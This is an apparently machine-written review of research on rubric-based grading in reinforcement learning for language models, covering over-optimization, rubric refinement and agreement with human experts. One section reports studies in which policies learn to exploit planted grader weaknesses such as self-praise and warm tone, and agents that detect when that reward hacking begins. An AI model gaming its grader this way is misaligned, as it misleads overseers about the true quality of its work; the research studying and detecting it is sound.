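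However, stopping on time made little difference to the judges' scores. For medical policies of three sizes trained with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the signal lost at most 0.13 percentage points compared with stopping at the best possible moment, while following GPT-4o-mini's scores to the end lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The signal would be more useful where quality collapses, as it did in the story and research-plan experiments.

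But it might not work there, because it depends on the policy being able to use a rubric to write better, and rewriting Qwen3-8B's instructions had not improved its stories at all. The gap also doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the last check, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

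### What makes a policy find a grader's weakness

In ordinary training, a grader's errors overlap, so it is hard to tell why a policy exploits one and not another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known weaknesses in the grader. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B used the rubric to give each answer a clean score from 0 to 1. Another copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, which was certain words, a warm tone, self-praise or a rigid format. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average.

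Wang and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four features on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering HealthBench questions. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, but the time this took varied widely. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the bonus had clearly raised the total score and the feature had become common among the top answers.

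They found that policies discovered a weakness sooner when the rewarded feature tended to occur in good answers anyway. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in successful answers. If 30 per cent of successful answers praise themselves and 45 per cent of unsuccessful ones do, the ratio is (0.30/0.70) / (0.45/0.55), or about 0.52.

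| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

A likely reason is that training on the clean score already makes such features more common, so the policy soon produces them often enough to learn from the bonus. This is tentative, with only six runs, but it fits the medical results, because good answers also mention the right topics. A grader that accepts loose topical matches rewards something the policy is already learning to do, which may be why false credits were so common from the first check. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first in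 maths training by multiplying how often the policy produced the flawed answer by how often the grader accepted it.

How fast an exploit spreads seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66 per cent for the format. In the training runs, the format spread much more slowly than the others.

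Weaknesses that training takes a long time to find can still do the most damage. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained on the clean score alone and 42.8 for the untrained model. The self-praise took hold only after 460 steps, so a short trial run would have missed it.

### Finding the onset in the training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training logs for exploits. They gave it the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. It compares answers from early and late in training, hypothesizes what has changed, measures how common the suspected feature is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

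The better of its two versions found the exploit in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents of computing per run. General coding agents also found the exploit in every run but dated its start less accurately. Simpler monitors, which judged answers from 16 fixed steps without comparing them over time, missed three of the six. Showing these monitors the scores didn't help. A single answer that ends with a friendly phrase looks harmless, and the problem shows only when almost every answer ends that way.

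All six test runs contained an exploit, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted weakness, and most of these weaknesses left an obvious trace in the text. Credit wrongly given for vague or partial answers leaves no such trace, and finding it would require checking the answers against the rubric again.

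## Adding, dropping and ordering criteria during training

Five teams have changed the criteria, or how a grader applies them, to reduce false credits and make up for gaps in rubrics. All five report gains, whereas Ye and Benton gained little from rewriting their story rubrics after the first round.

### Adding criteria while the policy trains

A rubric written before training can't list faults that the policy hasn't developed yet. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues have a language model look for such faults at every training step. They start from rubrics that people wrote for each prompt, with about 10 criteria for everyday requests and 18 for questions in science and maths. Each step then works as follows:

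1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt. A control model, which is either the initial policy or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs, each with one answer from either model. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
3. The procedure removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
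4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers with the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds the irrelevant fact that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid. Both get full marks until comparing them produces a criterion that separates them. Many of the new criteria, such as avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration", discourage padding.

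Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the difference between the ideal training step and the actual one is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. If a complete rubric would have 20 points and the existing one covers 12, adding missing criteria worth 4 points halves this limit. However, the proof assumes that the grader applies every criterion correctly, so it accounts for criteria missing from the rubric but not for credit the grader gives by mistake.

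The paper reports gains of up to 25 per cent (meaning percentage points) over the untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judge compares answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model. Most of that gain came from training on the original rubrics.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
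| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With criteria added from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With criteria added from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Adding criteria from pairs contributed 8.6 points. After correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, the total gain over the untrained model falls from 25 points to about two. The added criteria still helped, but much of the 25-point gain probably reflects longer answers.

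Pairs of answers worked better than single answers, perhaps because a difference is easier to spot than an omission. But the single answers given to o3-mini came from the initial policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pairing or the use of outputs from the current policy mattered more.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that some grading errors matter far more than others. They consider the same ideal policy as Monteiro Paes and colleagues, one that makes the best trade-off between the grader's score and a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. Suppose that the true quality of the initial policy's outputs is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and so are the grader's scores. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of an output that the grader scores $u$, the trained policy beats the initial one with probability

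$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the exponential gives the highest-scoring tenth of outputs 63 per cent of the weight and the bottom half less than 1 per cent. The effect of an error therefore depends on where it occurs:

| Grader's error, with $\lambda$ = 0.1 | Trained policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Ranks the worse half of outputs in reverse order | 89.8% |
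| Ranks the better half of outputs in reverse order | 59.5% |

The KL divergence is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the policy learns to produce. The formula is simplified in that it gives equal scores to outputs of equal quality, whereas a real grader may score a padded answer above a concise one that is just as good.

If the argument is right, a rubric writer should study excellent answers, which a weak policy rarely produces. Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The procedure scores a pool of strong answers with this rubric and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then revises the rubric to capture what distinguishes the two, and the cycle repeats. In one medical case, two good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for saying that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.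 All of this happens before training, and the rubrics then stay fixed.

To test the idea, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a version of the base model that has already had further training. They also measured how often each set of rubrics ranked two answers in the same order as GPT-4.1, counting ties as errors.

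| Answers used to refine the rubrics | Win rate, health | Correct order, strong answers | Correct order, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

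Refinement improved accuracy mainly on strong answers, as the argument predicts. The last two rows fit the argument less well, since the more varied pairs gave a better policy despite slightly lower accuracy on strong answers. In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. With rubrics refined on several varied pairs, over-optimization began much later. Strong answers were also useful without any rubric, as supervised fine-tuning on the strong model's answers gave a win rate of 25.8 per cent, higher than training with the unrefined rubrics.

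GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics conveyed its own preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria. HealthBench scores rose from 0.300 with the unrefined rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones.

### Leaving out criteria at random

The method in *Rubric Dropout* needs no new criteria. At each training step, Yang and colleagues remove a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria for each prompt, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable. The grader still marks every criterion in a single call, so the method requires no extra grading.

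Dropping criteria at random is an idea borrowed from neural network training, where randomly switching off units stops a network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Suppose one answer leads the group average by six points, all from a single criterion for clear organization, which it meets with a stock template. Another answer has the same lead but gets one point from each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both leads average three points. The template's lead is either six or zero, with a standard deviation of 3, while the other answer's lead has a standard deviation of only 1.2. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from the answer that is better on several criteria.

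The template still gets the same average score, so dropout should slow its spread but not stop it. Yang and colleagues describe this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They tested dropout on Qwen3 policies of three sizes, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. The table shows how many percentage points higher GPT-4o-mini's scores were than Claude's late in training, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

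| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

Dropout narrowed the gap in five of the six settings, but a large gap always remained. For the 8B policy, dropping half of the criteria raised the scores Claude gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. The best scores at any point in training rose much less, from 31.2 to 31.5 per cent in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 per cent in science. Dropout mainly slows the later decline, so it is most useful to a team that can't tell when to stop training.

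Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the effect of random dropping. If three criteria all reward clear organization, dropping each with a probability of 50 per cent removes all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered Claude's scores. Its late score in medicine fell to 27.0 per cent, below the result with no intervention.

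### One criterion at a time, judged in pairs

The methods so far use a commercial model from OpenAI as the grader. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) instead use a frozen copy of the policy itself, Qwen3-4B. They wrote 13 criteria for short fiction, from following the prompt to originality, and introduce one every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

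For each criterion, the grader compares all eight stories written for a prompt in pairs instead of scoring them, and a story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Every win is another story's loss, so the average reward is always 0.5. The rewards therefore can't all rise towards the maximum, as the weak grader's scores did in Ye and Benton's later rounds.

Motwani and colleagues describe when such a grader can improve a policy. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true quality between two outputs to the same prompt. Keeping the output that the grader prefers, instead of choosing at random, raises the expected quality by

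$$\text{Gap} = \mathbb{E}|\Delta| \times \nu$$

where $\nu$ is the grader's chance of picking the better output, minus one half, with larger differences counting for more. If stories differ by 10 points on average and the grader picks the better one 70 per cent of the time, whatever the difference, the gap is 10 × 0.2, or 2 points. A small training step then improves the policy in proportion to the gap. The gain disappears if the outputs become equally good or the grader can no longer tell them apart, and it turns negative if the grader prefers the worse ones.

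They chose the 100-step interval after training each policy on a single criterion. The policies kept improving on their criteria, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

After 1,300 training steps with the full method, three people with a professional background in creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories. They preferred the trained policy's story to the untrained model's 70.5 per cent of the time, with moderate agreement among themselves. This is unusually good evidence for a method with such a weak grader, but they did not compare the curriculum with ordinary rubric training. Model judges made that comparison indirectly, by comparing each variant's stories with the untrained model's on two sets of prompts, FictionBench and Creative Writing Bench. On Creative Writing Bench, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 all gave the curriculum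 a higher win rate than ordinary rubric training. The table shows GPT-5.2's verdicts, which cover more of the variants.

| How the policy was trained | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing Bench win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Scores, random dropout | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Scores, criteria added in order | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Pairs, all criteria at once | 69.6% | 68.2% |
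| Pairs, criteria added in order | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Comparing stories in pairs accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the criteria in order contributed about four points on FictionBench and one on the other test, though the FictionBench figures come from only 40 pairs of stories per comparison. The particular order doesn't seem to matter, since three random orders gave FictionBench win rates of 73.9, 79.6 and 81.0 per cent, all at least as good as the planned order's.

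The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of stories. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per prompt, while scoring each story once takes eight gradings. With 16 stories, the number of comparisons is 1,560. If each step uses one prompt, a full run takes about 255,000 comparisons. This was feasible with a small model, and runs took one to three days on Nvidia A40 processors. For larger groups, Motwani and colleagues suggest tournaments that don't compare every pair.

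### Training the rubric writer and the grader in turn

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, change the models behind the rubric. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric after reading only the prompt, and the other uses it to choose between two answers. Both start with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic rubrics and judgements. They then take turns at reinforcement learning on pairs of answers with known preferences:

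1. The writer stays fixed and produces one rubric for each pair. The grader earns a reward for choosing the preferred answer, and a further reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.
2. The grader stays fixed. The writer earns 1 if its rubric leads the grader to the preferred answer and 0 otherwise.

For example, the prompt might ask for an apology to a customer whose parcel is late. If both answers are polite, a rubric about politeness leaves the grader to guess, while a rubric that asks for a new delivery date might lead it to the preferred answer. But the grader would still guess right about half the time, and the politeness rubric would earn the reward whenever it did, so the rubric writer learns from a noisy signal.

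Noise in the training signal explains why the grader is trained first. A grader that chooses correctly with probability $p$ produces a reward with variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for guessing and 0.09 at 90 per cent accuracy. For the writer, differences between the rubrics it tries add further noise. Xu and colleagues show that, under an assumption about the size of the updates, the writer's training signal is noisier than the grader's early in training.

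The trained pair scored 4.7 per cent higher on average than earlier systems on nine tests of reward models, which measure agreement with recorded preferences. Policies trained on its verdicts also improved. But both parts are fixed by the time a policy trains, so the rubrics don't respond to new faults in the policy's answers. Because the method changes the grader's weights, it is closer to Ye and Benton's fine-tuning than to their rubric updates.

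### Where the new judgement comes from

None of the five methods has an expert grade the policy's outputs during training.

| Method | Judgement behind the changes | Grader | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria added from pairs | o3-mini, starting from human-written rubrics | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Refinement on strong answers | GPT-4.1 and the models that wrote the answers | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-8B-Base |
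| Dropout | None | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B |
| Curriculum with pairs | None beyond the researchers' 13 criteria | Copy of the policy | Qwen3-4B |
| Alternating training | Preference labels from existing datasets | Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | Several tests of policy training |

The preference labels are the closest thing to new expert judgement, but they don't all come from people. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets used for Rubric-ARM's initial fine-tuning, contains feedback from AI models.

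Only the curriculum method clearly used an untrained grader as weak as the policy. GPT-4o-mini, though it looks weak beside Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied medical rubrics far more accurately than Qwen3-30B-A3B in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a larger relative of the policies in the dropout experiments. The results for added criteria, refinement and dropout may therefore depend on a grader that can already apply most criteria. All three of these methods also come from teams that include Scale AI researchers.

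### Why later story rubrics helped less

Ye and Benton's later rubrics drew on fresh gradings from the stand-in expert, so a lack of new judgement can't explain why they helped so little. Part of the contrast with the other teams' results comes from what each team measured. The headline gains of 25 points and 70.5 per cent compare a trained policy with an untrained one. Ye and Benton's first round also produced a large gain over the untrained policy, but the later rounds added disappointingly little. It is fairer to compare those later rounds with the 8.6 points gained from adding criteria, or the one to four points from adding them in order.

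Measured progress also depends on whether the judge compares stories directly or scores them separately. Motwani and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a successor to the expert in Ye and Benton's story experiments, as one of their judges. It preferred the trained policy's stories in 59.2 per cent of direct comparisons, but when it scored stories separately out of 100, the average fell from 40.8 to 40.0. Ye and Benton measured progress by average scores of this kind, so they might have missed an improvement that comparisons would have shown.

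Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. Adding criteria can change the rubric at every step, and the curriculum changes it every 100 steps, about when training on a single criterion starts to do harm. Ye and Benton waited until the expert's scores had clearly fallen, and by then the policy had learned habits that were hard to undo.

But earlier changes might not have been enough with Qwen3-8B as the grader. The most similar case is the curriculum with scores instead of pairs, in which a weak grader scores stories under changing criteria. It did no better than a fixed rubric on FictionBench (55.7 against 57.5 per cent). On HealthBench, the same method improved the untrained model's score by 13.4 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for a fixed rubric. A small model can probably check whether an answer lists side effects more reliably than it can score a story's emotional resonance.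 The health criteria also drew on HealthBench's own rubrics, which gave them an advantage on that test.

These results suggest that Ye and Benton's updates might have worked better if the weak grader had compared stories instead of scoring them. This would be practical if the grader applied the whole rubric at once. Ye and Benton grade eight stories per topic six times each, for 48 gradings, while comparing every pair once would take 28 comparisons of two stories each. If the later rubrics still added nothing with comparisons, the more likely explanation would be that Qwen3-8B can't recognize the remaining faults even with two stories side by side.

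## Do graders with rubrics agree with human experts?

In the story and research-plan experiments, Claude played the expert, so they tested only whether rubrics bring one language model closer to another. People might judge the same work quite differently, as the readers in LitBench often did. In Goel and colleagues' study, human experts spent 225 hours comparing research plans from two policies, but nobody tested whether the rubrics had brought the weak grader closer to those experts. Other researchers have measured graders' agreement with people directly.

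### Small judges and damaged medical answers

The most favourable results come from Gunjal and colleagues, who tested judges of 3 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each judge rated medical answers from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. The answers came in pairs, one vetted by clinicians and the other a copy that OpenAI's o3 had made worse, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People checked that the copies were worse. A judge got a pair right if it gave the vetted answer the higher rating.

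In a study by Scale AI, rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and the smallest judges gained most. The best rubrics were written by a model with access to a reference answer. Judges were less accurate with rubrics written without one, but still more accurate than with plain ratings. Scale AI describes accuracy with the reference-based rubrics as high and stable even for the smallest judges.

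The test is easier than it sounds, because the model probably wrote the rubric from the vetted answer. Suppose the vetted answer includes advice to seek help within 24 hours, and o3 deletes that advice from the copy. The rubric will then probably contain a criterion that only the vetted answer meets, and a very small model can check for it. The test contains no pairs of answers from doctors who disagree about what to tell the patient, which would be much harder to grade.

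Gunjal and colleagues also used judges of different sizes to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the resulting policy's score.

| Judge during training | With rubrics | Without rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Rubrics helped the 7B judge most, and it is the closest to Ye and Benton's weak graders because it is no larger than the policy it trains. But with rubrics it also produced a better policy than the 14B and 32B judges. Greater ability can hardly explain that, so differences of a point or two in this table may well be due to chance.

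In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues varied the source of the rubrics and tested the policies on HealthBench.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing besides the question and answer | 0.239 |
| A reference answer | 0.317 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 0.320 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 0.348 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 0.359 |

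Human-written rubrics did no better than the ones a model derived from a good reference answer, even though HealthBench scores answers by physicians' criteria. The rubric writer's ability mattered less than the reference answer. When six models, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o, wrote rubrics without a reference answer, the resulting scores were all between 0.311 and 0.342. On these medical questions, a model can write a useful rubric if it has an expert's answer to work from.

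### Criteria written from the request alone

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap between human and model rubrics. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, on subjects from general chat to coding and safety, and kept only difficult ones. In some pairs, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, looked tidier or sounded more confident. In others, the request had unstated requirements, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents.

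Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the two answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most final rubrics have four to six criteria. Language models then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the request, and with the human rubric.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
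| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, two of the seven graders did worse than guessing, which is less surprising given that the worse answer looks better in many of the pairs. All seven did better with rubrics they wrote themselves, though most gained only a few points. Human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points.

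More computing did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with only two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0 per cent with its own full rubric.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the human criteria each of five rubric-writing methods found. The best, CheckEval, which starts from broad headings that people chose, covered 53.8 per cent. It wrote an average of 14.6 criteria per request, and 68.7 per cent of them matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call such criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh. The human rubrics contain only essential requirements, so they could leave out a sensible criterion. An extra criterion does harm if the grader lets it outweigh a requirement that matters.

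These results are hard to reconcile with the medical ones. In the HealthBench experiment, rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave about three quarters of the improvement that human rubrics did. In RubricBench, GPT-5.1's own rubrics gave only a tenth of the improvement from human rubrics, and DeepSeek-V3.2's gave about two fifths. Much of the difference is probably due to RubricBench's use of difficult pairs. The gap between model-written and human rubrics should be smaller on ordinary pairs, but over-optimization tends to produce difficult ones.

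Even with human rubrics, GPT-4o-mini remained about ten points behind the other graders. The main comparison also didn't give a weak grader a rubric from a stronger model, which is the combination in Ye and Benton's experiments. Giving GPT-4o-mini the rubrics that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for itself would be an easy way to test how much of the advantage of human rubrics a stronger model's rubrics can provide.

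### A rubric that accepts an impossible promise

One request in RubricBench asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". A short program can't cover every case, because SQL has many dialects and some of its features have no direct counterpart in MongoDB, which stores documents instead of tables.

The human rubric first requires an answer to acknowledge that handling every case is unrealistic. The answer must then state which queries it supports and which it leaves out, and supply code for the supported ones. The model's rubric instead requires the answer to handle "all the cases". It also requires a particular software library and code structure, neither of which the user asked for.

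| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| What it offers | A partial converter that claims to handle everything | A converter for a stated subset of queries, with a warning that full coverage is infeasible |
| Verdict with the human rubric | Reject, because the claim is misleading | Accept |
| Verdict with the model's rubric | Accept, because it passes the implementation checks | Reject, because it is incomplete |

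A policy trained with the model's rubric would learn to make the false claim. A more careful grader would not help, because B does fail the completeness criterion.

Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rejects that answer and accepts one that assumes 3 per cent.

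Both mistakes come from basing the criteria on the request alone. Expert gradings might prevent them, but only if the few that the rubric writer reads include a similar case.

Even with the human rubrics, no grader got much above 85 per cent. Some of the remaining errors are probably on pairs that people would disagree about, but Zhang and colleagues also found graders that misapplied correct criteria. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The grader noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the grader chose between them by counting how many of the other criteria each one met.

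### Attorneys who scored and attorneys who compared

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics did not work well even for human experts. Researchers at Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey recruited 51 attorneys, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a checklist for closing a deal or counterarguments to a brief.

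Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the work at three intended levels of quality. The prompts differed only in a profile that set six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". For each task, an attorney received one output at each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs, choosing the better one each time. About 17 attorneys used each method on each task.

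The researchers then ranked the three levels for each task. For rubrics they used the average scores. For comparisons they used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level $q$ a strength $\theta_q$ such that

$$\Pr(q \text{ beats } q') = \frac{e^{\theta_q}}{e^{\theta_q}+e^{\theta_{q'}}}$$

A level whose strength is 1.1 higher than another's should win about three comparisons in four.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the resulting order is to the intended one. With three levels it simplifies to

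$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{4}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank it received. The correct order gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. Random orders average zero. The table shows the average over all 30 tasks.

| Judges | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.421 | −0.250 |

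The excellent level came out above the intermediate one in 29 of the 30 tasks when attorneys compared outputs in pairs, and in 17 when they scored them with rubrics. Comparing took a median of 1.92 minutes per pair, while scoring took 4.74 minutes per output.

GPT-5.4 also did better with comparisons than with rubrics, but it was far from matching the attorneys. The rank correlation between its orderings and theirs was 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. With rubrics, it scored the excellent level above the good one in only 7 of 30 tasks. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini came closer to the attorneys on comparisons, with a correlation of 0.611.

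The time saved by comparing outputs instead of scoring them depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs form three pairs, so both methods took three judgements per task. With eight outputs, comparing all 28 pairs at the same speed would take 54 minutes, while scoring would take 38. Comparing unfamiliar outputs might take longer, since the attorneys saw each output twice and presumably read it more carefully the first time.

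### What the legal rubrics measured

Each task in the legal study had its own rubric, in the form of a checklist. Legal experts had written the rubrics for Harvey's BigLaw Bench, a private collection of tasks compiled in 2024, and other legal experts had reviewed them. An output earns points for required elements of substance, structure and style, and loses points for invented or irrelevant material. A question about the correct filing form for a contested shareholder proposal has two criteria, while an email about what a client may do between signing and closing a deal has 26.

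Ordinary noise is unlikely to explain the poor result, because the researchers averaged about 17 scores for each level. If the scores for each level have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100 and independent errors, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 6.9 points. A true difference of ten points between the excellent and intermediate levels would then put them in the right order in about 93 per cent of tasks, but the actual figure was 57 per cent. The scores must therefore have depended only slightly, if at all, on the intended quality.

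A likely reason is that the outputs differed mainly in ways the checklists did not reward. The same model wrote all three from the same passages of the documents, so even the intermediate output may have included most of the required elements. An attorney comparing two memos can prefer the one that handles an ambiguous clause more carefully, even if no criterion covers that clause. However, completeness was one of the six qualities the prompts varied, and a checklist should detect missing points. If the excellent outputs were more complete, the rubrics failed to detect that too.

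The intended order is an imperfect standard. When the researchers checked it by having GPT-5.4 compare outputs, the model preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67. An instruction to be "excellent" may also change a memo's style in ways a reader notices without weighing the law. Because all six qualities rose and fell together, the attorneys never had to choose between a deep but imprecise memo and a precise but shallow one. The researchers acknowledge both problems and suggest that rubrics might do better on such mixed cases.

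The study also leaves open whether the written criteria or the scoring method was at fault. The attorneys with rubrics scored each output by adding up points, while the attorneys who compared outputs had no rubric, so nobody used the criteria to compare two outputs. In RubricBench, graders did use criteria to choose between two answers, and good criteria raised their accuracy by more than 25 points. Gunjal and colleagues obtained better policies when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating than when a formula added up the points. With rubrics by GPT-4o, the HealthBench scores were 0.319 for the overall rating and 0.298 for the formula. With rubrics by o3-mini, they were 0.311 and 0.256.

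So the legal study gives more reason to doubt point totals than written criteria. Ye and Benton's rubrics also give each output a separate point total, and could therefore have the same weakness. They have an advantage over the legal checklists, because Opus based them on differences between good and bad stories that the expert had graded. It is unknown whether that is enough to persuade human readers.

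### The same rubric with different graders

Having a strong model write a rubric for a weaker one assumes that both will read it the same way. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this assumption with five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o and Llama wrote rubrics for two kinds of text, and different models then applied each rubric to the same outputs.

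The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the models' scores agree perfectly and close to 0 if the scores depend much more on the model than on the text. The ranges cover the separate criteria in each rubric.

| Text | Rubric by Llama 3.3 | Rubric by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | 0.73 to 0.81 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| Summaries of biomedical papers | −0.02 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.19 |

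The rubrics transferred fairly well to conversations, where models agreed on coherence and depth but less on creativity and humour. For biomedical summaries, the models did not agree even on relevance or clarity.

Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own way of evaluating, which only partly transfers to other models. Their evidence is mixed. They found that models apply their own rubrics consistently, but they measured this by comparing a model's scores with and without examples in the prompt. A model's scores will usually agree more with each other than with another model's, whoever wrote the rubric.

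The models also had trouble with human-written rubrics. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.81 on the conversations, but only at −0.09 to 0.30 on the biomedical summaries. Adding scored examples raised GPT-4o's correlation on the summaries from 0.14 to 0.30 but slightly lowered those of Llama and Mixtral. The models may have been unable to tell good biomedical summaries from bad ones, in which case no rubric would have carried over. The summaries may also have been too similar in quality, which lowers any correlation.

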